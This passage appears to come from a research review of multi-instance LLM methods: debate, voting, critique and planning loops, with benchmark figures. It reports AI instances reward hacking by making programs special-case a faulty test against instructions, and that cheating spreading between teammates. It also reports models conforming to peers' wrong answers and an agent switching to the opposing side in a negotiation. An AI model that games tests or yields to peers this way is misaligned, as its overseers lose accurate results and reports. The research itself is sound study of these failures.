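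With a limit of 100 tokens, debate averaged 37.0 per cent and a single instance 29.0 per cent, but the single instance led by 41.8 to 38.8 per cent at 1,000 tokens and by 42.6 to 42.0 per cent at 10,000. Debate was the most consistent of the five multi-instance designs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, it beat the ordinary single instance at every limit from 500 tokens up, including by 47.0 to 41.9 per cent at 5,000.

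That exception involves the strongest model in the study, so better models may gain more from debate. But debate's lead could also come from differences in how much of the same token limit each design used. A single Gemini instance tended to stop thinking well before its limit, while designs with several calls produced more visible reasoning. When Tran and Kiela asked the single instance to consider several interpretations before answering, its score at 5,000 tokens rose to 45.5 per cent, which removed most of debate's lead.

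With the smaller models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, a single instance with the same token limit as each debater was right at least as often as the group in 47 per cent of the 980 combinations. Whether debate beats a single instance therefore seems to depend on the model and the token limit. The evidence that debate fails to beat a vote is more consistent.

### How far the results reach

None of these comparisons includes the leading models of late 2026. Most used open models with fewer than 40 billion weights, and the strongest model in any of the debates was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Tran and Kiela tested later versions of Gemini, but used them only to compare a single instance with a chain of workers, not with a debate. The single instance usually did slightly better.

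The bias toward small models is partly deliberate. Ferreira and colleagues chose them because leading models already answer nearly every question on standard tests correctly, which leaves debate little to improve. Testing debate on those models would require harder questions whose answers are still easy to check.

The case for voting applies to models of any size, because independent errors cancel in the same way. But the martingale theorem might fit stronger models less well if they are better at telling sound arguments from faulty ones. Models trained to reason at length also respond differently to debate. Bertalanic and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten instances of such a model, Qwen3 8B, debate for three rounds. The instances changed their answers only 2.2 to 6.1 per cent of the time, compared with 42 to 90 per cent for models of similar size without this training.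 On one test, the debate scored 4 points higher than a vote over the ten first answers, but used three times as many calls.

A program can easily count votes when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, but proofs are harder because two correct ones may have hardly a sentence in common. Choi and colleagues had no vote to compare against when they had instances debate summaries of news articles, so they tracked the best summary in each round. Its overlap with a human-written summary barely changed. For longer pieces of work, a person or a program has to judge the attempts or combine them, and the benchmark results do not show whether debate would do that better than a separate judge.

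## When do instances talk each other out of the right answer?

If a debate ends with fewer right answers than it began with, some instances must have given up correct answers. Typically, an instance with the right answer reads a peer's confident wrong answer and switches to it. It treats the peer's answer as independent evidence, although the two instances may share many of the same errors. The result is degenerate agreement, in which the instances agree because they are alike or accommodating rather than because the evidence supports their answer.

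In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) gives an example from a panel of seven models that judged whether programs were correct. One model had found a real bug, but after reading the other verdicts it withdrew its objection and wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

### How often debates lose right answers

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran two-round debates using Du and colleagues' procedure, with groups of three drawn from GPT-4o mini and two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For half of the groups, the table shows the percentage of questions that a majority vote got right before and after the debate.

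| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the changes are no larger than the statistical error of about 2 points. But the group of two Llama instances and one Mistral instance lost 7 to 8 points on every test, even though the better model was in the majority.

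Individual instances changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. Ferreira and colleagues instead found more corrections than new errors, but their models were more accurate on average, so the peers' answers were more often worth adopting.

### Second thoughts without peers

An instance that changes its answer during a debate might have changed it anyway if asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They had five instances of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then took 1,040 questions on which the five disagreed and asked each instance to answer again in three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

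The instances changed 37 per cent of their answers on their own. They switched 29 per cent of the remaining answers to a peer's answer when they saw the peers' answers without any reasons. These 960 switches included 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another. The instances switched another 487 answers only when they could also read the peers' reasoning, and these switches included 146 corrections and 166 new errors. The arguments therefore introduced slightly more errors than they corrected, even though arguments are what should allow a debate to beat a vote. The numbers of corrections and new errors were close to the balance that the martingale theorem assumes.

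These rates depend heavily on the model. When asked again without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 per cent of its answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74 per cent.

Shu ran a similar control with the panel of seven models, each from a different company. The models first judged each program alone, then judged it again after reading the other six verdicts with excerpts of the reasoning. One round raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent. In a separate run, Shu asked each model to carefully judge again without seeing any other verdict. This alone produced about 80 per cent of the rise in unanimity. Showing the models the real verdicts without the reasoning produced 91.5 per cent of it.

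The debate removed a useful warning sign, which was disagreement among the models. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. Someone who checked only the disputed verdicts would have caught most of the errors before the debate and none after it. These figures cover only the 291 programs for which all seven models gave readable verdicts in every round, and those programs were easier than average.

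### The pull of a majority

Hao and colleagues also chose the peers' answers themselves, to see how an instance responds to different majorities. The instance answered correctly 5.6 per cent of the time when none of its four peers was right, 14.0 per cent when one was, 61.2 per cent when two were, and 89.2 per cent when three were. A single correct peer made little difference when the other three were wrong.

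Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer a mathematical account of this pull. In their model, an instance infers an underlying idea, such as a way of reading the question, and bases its response on that idea. If x is the question and z₁ to zₙ are the responses it has just read, the weight it gives to an idea θ is

weight(θ) = P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × ... × P(zₙ | θ)

Each response multiplies the odds of the idea it supports, as though it were a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the odds based on the question alone are 4 to 1 in favour of the right idea, and each wrong response doubles the odds of the wrong idea. After two wrong responses the odds are even. After three they are 2 to 1 in favour of the wrong idea, and after ten they are 256 to 1.

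Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses given to an instance grows without limit, its next response comes to depend only on the idea they share, not on the question. They also prove that in a debate among copies of one model, the chance that another round changes the most likely idea approaches zero as the number of copies grows. The theorems apply to very large groups, so they don't establish how strong this effect is among three or five instances.

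*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that the group as a whole adopts a bias once the models' tendency to conform passes a threshold. This threshold depends on the models' initial bias and the randomness of their answers.

In Shu's panel, 96.3 per cent of changed verdicts moved toward the majority that the model had just seen. Conformity may not explain all of this, because the majority was usually right and a model that rechecked the code would often have ended up agreeing with it. Shu therefore replaced the real verdicts with random ones, and 89.5 per cent of changes still followed the displayed majority. But each random verdict had an 82 per cent chance of being "correct", so a display of six had a "correct" majority about 92 per cent of the time and an "incorrect" majority only about 1 per cent of the time. Most of the programs were in fact correct, so the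 models may have moved toward that verdict for reasons unrelated to the display. Hao and colleagues' experiment is more convincing, because they first excluded the answers that changed without peers.

Recovering a correct minority answer after the debate is also difficult. According to Shu, *Minority Sentinel* (2026) tested an arbiter, a model that read the whole debate and could overturn the majority. The arbiter was right in only 42.7 per cent of its reversals, and overall accuracy fell by 1.37 points. A program trained to intervene more cautiously was right in 81.2 per cent of its reversals.

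### Shared mistakes

Conformity explains why a minority yields, but a wrong majority has to form first. Correlated errors make this more likely and also make agreement less informative. Suppose two instances each answer 70 per cent of four-option multiple-choice questions correctly. If they err independently and pick wrong options at random, they agree on the right answer 49 per cent of the time and on the same wrong one 3 per cent of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 94 per cent of the time. If they always give identical answers, an answer they agree on is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as one instance's answer.

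Using different models only partly solves this problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

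Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would probably also agree on them more often than chance. Either way, a matching answer looks like independent confirmation to a debater. Shared errors can also mislead an outside judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked the errors they shared with it as correct.

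### Agreeableness learned in training

Chat models' habit of agreeing with users, which they may learn from human ratings, could carry over to debates. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, looked for it in debates between instances of Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. When two Llama instances disagreed about a CommonsenseQA question and one of them was right, they agreed on a wrong answer or reached no agreement 86 per cent of the time.

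Yao and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini score how much each instance merely echoed the others. The scores correlated at 0.902 with how often instances gave up right answers. But part of this correlation comes from the scoring instructions, which listed changing an answer to match others as a sign of echoing.

Their other experiment tested the cause more directly. They gave each debater one of eight levels of instruction, from a "troublemaker" that disagrees readily to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. Two Qwen instances did worst on CommonsenseQA when both were peacemakers, but their accuracy stayed between 82.0 and 83.9 per cent across all 45 combinations. It was 83.6 per cent without the instructions, and a single Qwen instance scored 85.5 per cent. The instructions mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations for a mixed pair differed by 5.9 points.

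Other attempts to make instances less compliant have also had little success. Wynn and colleagues told instances that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers. Hao and colleagues used an intervention that discouraged switching to a peer's answer, whether or not the peer was right. It prevented both errors and corrections, so accuracy did not detectably improve.

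Accommodation can affect an instance's role as well as its answers. In *CAMEL*, the assistant sometimes started giving instructions instead of following them. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied a related failure in more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer's instance and a seller's instance with different interests. In one, the customer's instance began to talk like the hotel it was supposed to bargain with and proposed a package, which the hotel's instance accepted.

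The rate of such failures ranged from 5 to 70 per cent across models, and the failures began on average between the seventh and eighth turn. Models that reasoned before replying failed almost as often (32.8 per cent) as those that did not (37.7 per cent). Instances acting for customers failed more often than those acting for sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may emphasise the company's side of such conversations, so that models lack practice as the customer. They did not test this, and two Llama models trained for chat failed only about 10 per cent of the time.

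These failures are easy to miss because 93 per cent of all conversations still ended in a completed transaction. Telling the customer's instance to represent only the customer's interests helped somewhat. Requiring every reply to state the speaker's role reduced the failure rate to 9 per cent, although that test did not include Google's Gemini models, one of which had failed most often.

### Can an opponent free an instance from its first answer?

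Some researchers saw debate as a remedy for the opposite fault, in which a model sticks to a wrong answer. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), Liang and colleagues argued that once a model is confident in a solution, it cannot produce new ideas by reflecting on its own work, even if the solution is wrong. They called this problem "Degeneration-of-Thought". Their system used two debaters and a judge, so that an instance not committed to the solution could challenge it.

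Hao and colleagues' results count against the strong form of this claim. When GPT-4o reconsidered alone, it changed more than a third of its answers, and its accuracy on the disputed questions rose from 36.9 to 42.2 per cent. Debate, in which instances read their peers' answers and reasoning, raised individual accuracy further, to 45.9 per cent. But over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35 per cent of the time after either procedure, and debate used 57 per cent more tokens.

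The test was not entirely fair to Liang and colleagues. Their argument concerns confident errors, but disagreement among the five instances suggests that the model was unsure. Confident errors are harder to correct with either method. If all instances confidently make the same mistake, none of them dissents in an ordinary debate, and an opponent instructed to disagree still has to find the right answer.

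Adding a judge improved accuracy in Yao and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Pro. Two Qwen instances scored 71.1 per cent with a judge and 66.6 per cent without one, while a single instance scored 66.5 per cent. The debaters in this version were not told to oppose each other, so the gain cannot come from assigned opposition. Three instances without a judge scored 72.1 per cent, slightly higher than the pair with a judge.

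### Habits spread as well as answers

Instances can also pick up ways of working from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 instances, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. Each instance had to write a program and could run a set of tests on it. One test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told the instance to report a task it could not complete and forbade special treatment of the tests. An instance cheated if it broke this rule, for example by making its program return the wrong value for that one test.

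Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. In teams, each instance could open a record of the programs its teammates had submitted, each labelled as accepted or rejected. After seeing that a teammate's cheating program had been accepted, 94 per cent of instances cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

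An accepted cheat shows other instances a method that works and signals that they are allowed to use it. To separate the two effects, Vaid showed instances the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet of the 172 instances that then saw them, 59 also cheated. The label had a large effect, but many instances copied the method even when it had not been approved.

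Cheating could carry over to the next task. When the same conversation continued with a new problem and an empty record, 70 per cent of the instances that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When fresh instances took over with only the earlier instances' notes, 39 per cent cheated. The weights never changed, so whether the cheating carried over depended mostly on what remained in the context.

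Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 instances, where each instance could read six neighbours' unlabelled code. When the honest instances stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Of the instances with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Corrections spread through the same channels. When honest members of the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12 per cent of instances were cheating after three rounds. In small teams, a warning worked much better if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted. After the same warning, 20 per cent of instances cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was marked as accepted.

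These experiments generalize only to a limited extent, because no program could pass the tests without cheating, which made cheating unusually attractive, and because models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

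## Can one instance usefully criticise another's work or plan for it?

A critic judges another instance's draft, and a planner decides what another instance should do. Unlike a debater, neither has its own answer to defend or give up. Both roles seem promising because spotting a mistake in a proof is usually easier than finding the proof. Experiments in 2023 showed that models often made answers worse by reviewing them, but in 2025 a procedure built from the same steps solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.

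### Revision that made answers worse

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the simplest form of revision. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again, without being told whether its first answer was right. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two |
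|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Accuracy fell in every row. GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered only 200 questions per test, so the smallest drops could be chance, but GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA halved. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options on that test are often loosely relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer may push it towards one of them. The wording of the request also mattered. Across three wordings, Llama 2 scored between 43.5 and 58.0 per cent on GSM8K after one revision, all below its original 62.0.

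Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. In some of them, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revisions as soon as they matched. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent on CommonsenseQA. But random guessing would also raise the score under this method. Each question has five options, so a model that answers wrongly and then tries two of the other four will find the right one half the time, which would bring the score to 87.9 per cent.

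Another reported gain came from a poor first prompt. On a test of writing under constraints, the revision prompt contained instructions that the first prompt left out, and revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent. When the first prompt included those instructions, a single call scored 81.8 per cent, and revision lowered the score to 75.1 per cent.

In these tests the model reviewed its own answer within one conversation. A separate instance that saw only the answer, and not the conversation that produced it, might have judged it better.

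### A model critic and an exact checker

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, used separate calls to GPT-4 to write and criticise plans for Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver has to find moves that rearrange blocks into a given pattern. When the critic rejected a plan, it explained what was wrong and the writer tried again, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced the critic with VAL, a program that checks a plan move by move and never misjudges it.

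Out of 100 puzzles, GPT-4 solved 40 alone, 55 with the model critic and 88 with VAL. Even the gain from 40 to 55 may have little to do with the criticism itself, since the critic's objections also gave the writer more attempts. The critic approved 92 of the 100 final plans, including 38 of the 45 that were wrong.

The critic was probably better at judging a single plan than this suggests. The loop ended when the critic approved a plan, so a single mistaken approval produced a wrong final answer. In a follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 judge 500 Blocksworld plans, and it approved 18.6 per cent of the wrong ones. If each check is independent, a critic with that error rate has a 95 per cent chance of approving at least one of 15 wrong plans.

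The follow-up added three other puzzles. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that linked points differ. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the names of objects and actions disguised. Stechly and colleagues also varied how much feedback the writer got from an exact checker. In one version the checker reported only that the last answer was wrong, and in another it also named the first error. In a third, the writer got no feedback, and the program resent the original prompt without the earlier attempts until the checker accepted an answer or 15 attempts had failed. The table shows how many of 100 puzzles each method solved.

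| Puzzle | One answer | Model critic | Checker, verdict only | Checker, first error named | Checker, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

GPT-4 did worse with the model critic than with a single answer on every puzzle except Blocksworld. With an exact checker it always did better, and most of the gain remained even when the writer received no criticism. A majority vote over 15 answers hardly improved on a single answer, perhaps because these puzzles have many valid solutions, so correct answers may not match.

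Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of feedback made little difference, but their Blocksworld results don't support this. Naming the first error raised the number of solved puzzles from 60 to 87, while 25 fresh attempts solved 72. In the 2023 study, the writer solved 43 of 50 puzzles when VAL named the first error and 37 when the feedback was only that the plan was wrong. Naming every error instead of the first brought no further gain in either study. Accurate criticism can therefore help a writer, at least on some tasks, but GPT-4's own criticism was often inaccurate. In graph colouring, for example, it objected to links that were not in the network.

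### When a critic helps

GPT-4 failed as a critic mostly by rejecting good work. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld, so the writer discarded right answers and ran out of rounds. Whether one round of criticism helps depends on how often the critic objects and on what the writer does next. Suppose a share p of the drafts is right. The critic objects to a wrong draft with probability a, and the writer then fixes it with probability u. It objects to a right draft with probability b, and the writer then spoils it with probability v. One round changes accuracy by

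(1 − p) × a × u − p × b × v

The first term counts repairs and the second counts damage. For example, a critic might object to 80 per cent of wrong drafts and 10 per cent of right ones, and the writer might then fix 30 per cent of the flagged wrong drafts and spoil half of the flagged right ones. If half the drafts are right to begin with, a round of criticism raises accuracy by 9.5 points. If 90 per cent are right, the same process lowers it by 2.1 points, because there are fewer wrong drafts to fix and more right ones to spoil. This may be part of the reason why GPT-4's accuracy fell on GSM8K, where it started at 95.5 per cent.

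The condition is simpler if the writer starts afresh after each rejection and each new draft has the same chance of being right. The share of right answers among approved drafts is then

p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

This is higher than p whenever a is greater than b, which means the critic rejects wrong work more often than right work. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 93.5 per cent of wrong answers and 95.8 per cent of right ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right. In ordinary Blocksworld, it rejected 81.4 per cent of wrong plans and 15.5 per cent of right ones, and the critic did help.

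Even a good critic doesn't help if the writer can neither use its objections nor ever produce a correct draft. If the writer can't solve a puzzle, every draft is wrong, and each extra round gives the critic another chance to approve one by mistake.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the critic's contribution into a quantity that one can measure without any revision. A writer W produces many answers to each question, a critic C scores them, and a program discards the low-scoring ones. If J is the average quality of a set of answers, the generation-verification gap is

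gap(W, C) = J(answers of W that C keeps) − J(all answers of W)

If 40 per cent of a model's answers are right, and 50 per cent of the answers its critic keeps are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. The gap is positive if the critic gives higher scores to better answers. When the same model writes and scores the answers, a positive gap means that it can recognise better answers among its own.

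Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers to each question. On maths problems, small models such as Llama 2 7B had a gap of zero or less with nearly every method of checking, even though some of their answers were right. Medium and large models had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasons before giving a verdict. The researchers also divided the gap by the room for improvement, since a model already right 99 per cent of the time can gain at most one point. With some methods of checking, this relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computing used in the model's initial training.

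The gap is not always large when a task is much easier to check than to solve. A finished sudoku can be checked by looking for repeated numbers, yet on small four-by-four sudokus, Qwen2 7B solved 2.1 per cent and had no gap. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8 per cent and had a gap of 17.0 points, so about a quarter of the answers it kept were right. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but few checked sudokus.

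Filtering answers made almost no difference on factual questions. Qwen2 72B answered 41.5 per cent of one set correctly, and filtering its answers changed this by less than a percentage point. A model that has not learned a fact has no more basis for checking an answer than for giving one. Another instance of the same model is therefore a poor safeguard against factual errors, unless it can look things up.

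When the writer and critic were different models, strengthening only the critic widened the gap, while strengthening only the writer narrowed it, because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Progress in models can therefore widen or narrow the gap, and a new critic has to improve faster than the writers whose work it checks.

Combining more than one kind of verdict also helped. Song and colleagues had models judge answers as correct or incorrect, with and without written reasons, and rate them from 1 to 10. Each method alone gave Qwen2 72B a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points on maths problems. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7 points. One weakness of the ratings was that every model tested gave its own answers a 10 more often than any other score.

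### Write, check and revise

By 2025, models could write long proofs, and some could find faults in them. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model as both writer and critic, without web search, code or any other tool:

1. The writer drafts a proof. The prompt ranks rigour above reaching the final answer and asks for partial results if the writer cannot find a complete solution.
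2. The writer reviews and improves its draft.
3. The critic goes through the proof step by step and lists every problem it finds.
4. Optionally, a further call reviews the list and deletes objections that are mistaken.
5. The writer revises the proof in response to the list, and the program returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a proof that passes the check five times and gives up on one that keeps showing serious problems.

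The critic's prompt tells it not to repair anything, only to sort problems into critical errors, which break the chain of reasoning, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. After a critical error, the critic skips the steps that depend on that error but still checks independent parts of the proof. After a gap, it assumes the conclusion holds and continues. Its list of problems can therefore cover the whole proof, not just the first fault.

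Step 4 can remove false alarms, and a writer that disagrees with an objection is free to keep its argument and explain it more clearly. This lowers v, the chance in the earlier formula that an unjustified objection spoils good work.

The five checks guard against the opposite mistake, accepting a flawed proof. If the critic overlooks a certain error 30 per cent of the time and its checks are independent, it will overlook the error five times in a row only 0.2 per cent of the time. But a critic that wrongly objects to a sound proof 10 per cent of the time will pass it five times in a row only 59 per cent of the time, so the loop often has to run longer. The checks are also unlikely to be fully independent, because all five come from the same weights and Huang and Yang set the temperature to 0.1 for two of their three models. A critic that does not understand a step may therefore overlook the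 error every time.

With each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5), the procedure solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics contests, had used a simpler procedure with the same models, in which each wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose the one it considered best. Gemini scored 31.6 per cent, Grok 21.4 and GPT-5 38.1. MathArena later tested Huang and Yang's procedure on a university contest with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 94.5 per cent with the procedure and 57.7 per cent alone. The improvement would have moved it from 92nd place to third among the 434 human contestants.

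Google's Aletheia, from 2026, uses a similar loop for research mathematics. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), it has separate instances for generating, verifying and revising, all based on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons at length. Unlike Huang and Yang's procedure, Aletheia can search the web and use other outside tools. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says it uses them to search the literature, look up theorems instead of inventing them, and check complicated expressions. These tools address the weakness that Song and colleagues found on factual questions, since a critic can look up a cited theorem it doesn't know.

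### How much is due to the model and how much to the procedure?

Comparing the failures of 2023 with the successes of 2025 cannot answer this question, because the models, tasks and procedures all changed. But within the Olympiad experiment, each model scored far higher with the procedure than when it chose among 32 of its own attempts at a proof. The procedure therefore contributed something beyond that selection.

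It is less clear that criticism was decisive. Gemini had 32,768 thinking tokens per call, which Huang and Yang considered too few for a typical Olympiad problem. It almost always used them all on the first draft, so any further call gave it room to continue. Huang and Yang saw drafts improve noticeably in step 2, before the critic had read anything. They also ran the whole procedure "some number of times" for each problem, so the comparison with 32 attempts does not control for compute. A test of the critic's effect would replace its reports with a plain request to continue and give both versions the same number of tokens.

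Other work suggests that revision is not always necessary. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* also describes Nomos, which achieved top results on the problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates. Nomos had a model write many proofs in parallel, then scored and consolidated them without sending criticism back to a writer. Here, as in most of Stechly and colleagues' puzzles, the judge's verdict may have mattered more than its explanation.

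The model's ability matters most clearly when it acts as a critic. No procedure could have made useful a critic that rejected nearly every correct colouring. Huang and Yang report that their critics seldom missed a critical error, although the researchers kept no count. Song and colleagues' results also suggest that the model matters, since small models had no gap and the relative gap grew with the computing used in training. Some developers have also trained models specifically to judge. For DeepSeekMath-V2, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to write proofs, another to verify them and a third to check the verifier. Even on planning, where the early results were worst, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports gains from having a model criticise its own plans.

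The procedure therefore seems to need a strong model, which it then helps to produce more of the correct proofs it is capable of. Proofs are well suited to criticism because a critic can check each step separately and identify exactly which one fails.

### Judging work that cannot be checked step by step

Models have no such advantage when choosing a research project. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose judges were confident.

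In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The margin of error is about 10 points either way because there were so few pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would have agreed 77 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models at practical tasks, scored near chance. Almost every model tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank them.

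These scores measure agreement with experts, not whether a project would have succeeded, and the experts found the task hard too. Their estimated agreement was only 53 per cent before they talked, and 68 per cent among the confident judgements they made afterwards. Unlike the near-unanimity of Shu's panel of models, this rise is not simply due to partners giving way to each other, because Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's scores with those of a different pair. Part of the rise comes from leaving out judgements that the researchers were unsure of.

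A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, by the commenter's estimate, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. A critic with more time and access to the literature might do better. Models did somewhat better when the two proposals answered different questions, and Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on those pairs. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to pay too much attention to how directly each one answered it.

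Models also fall short when they have to do this kind of work instead of judging it. The research group Epoch AI gave them tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026 the leading models scored an average of 65 per cent against Epoch's requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

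A model that judges its own drafts may also be biased towards them. Song and colleagues found that models gave their own answers many ratings of 10, and took this as a sign of such a bias. If a critic favours text that resembles what it would have written, it will approve the writer's habits as well as its good ideas, and it may reject an outside contribution that would have improved the result. The writer and critic can then agree that the work is finished long before a person would accept it.

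### Planning for another instance

A plan is also a judgement about work not yet done, but a planner can revise it if results come back along the way. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight research problems typical of AI development. The model being tested chose an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the model then decided what to try next. Every model worked with the same coding agent, so differences in score came from how the models chose and interpreted experiments, not from programming skill. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

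Sherburn had 24 human experts do the same job, with at least two on each problem, and used the best attempt on each problem as the standard. Sherburn then measured how much experimental computing a planner needed to match that standard. A planner that matches the expert's score with half the computing the expert used has a multiplier of 2. Of 20 models released since 2023, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

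TasteVal's results differ sharply from those of *TASTE* but don't contradict them, because the tasks were different. In *TASTE*, a model had to predict experts' opinions from a written proposal. In TasteVal, every experiment tested the planner's last idea, so a poor choice led to a poor result that the planner could learn from. The problem was also fixed in advance, so the planner never had to decide whether it was worth solving.

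These results show that a model can plan well for another instance, but they don't show that the pair does better than one instance that both plans and carries out the work. Sherburn divided the roles to measure planning separately, not to find the best arrangement. Tran and Kiela compared the two arrangements and found that a single instance of Gemini usually did slightly better than a chain of planner and workers. The planner in that chain had to settle on a plan before any worker had found anything, so a mistake in the plan could affect every later step.

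## Have groups of instances produced results that are new to the world?

A group of instances has produced a result that was new to the world. In September 2026, about 10,000 communicating agents at OpenAI (instances that can use tools and work through many steps on their own) proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. A month later, OpenAI published results on 372 other open problems, and a single agent had produced almost every one of them. Nobody has measured how much the agents' messages contributed to the group's proof.

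### The Navier–Stokes run

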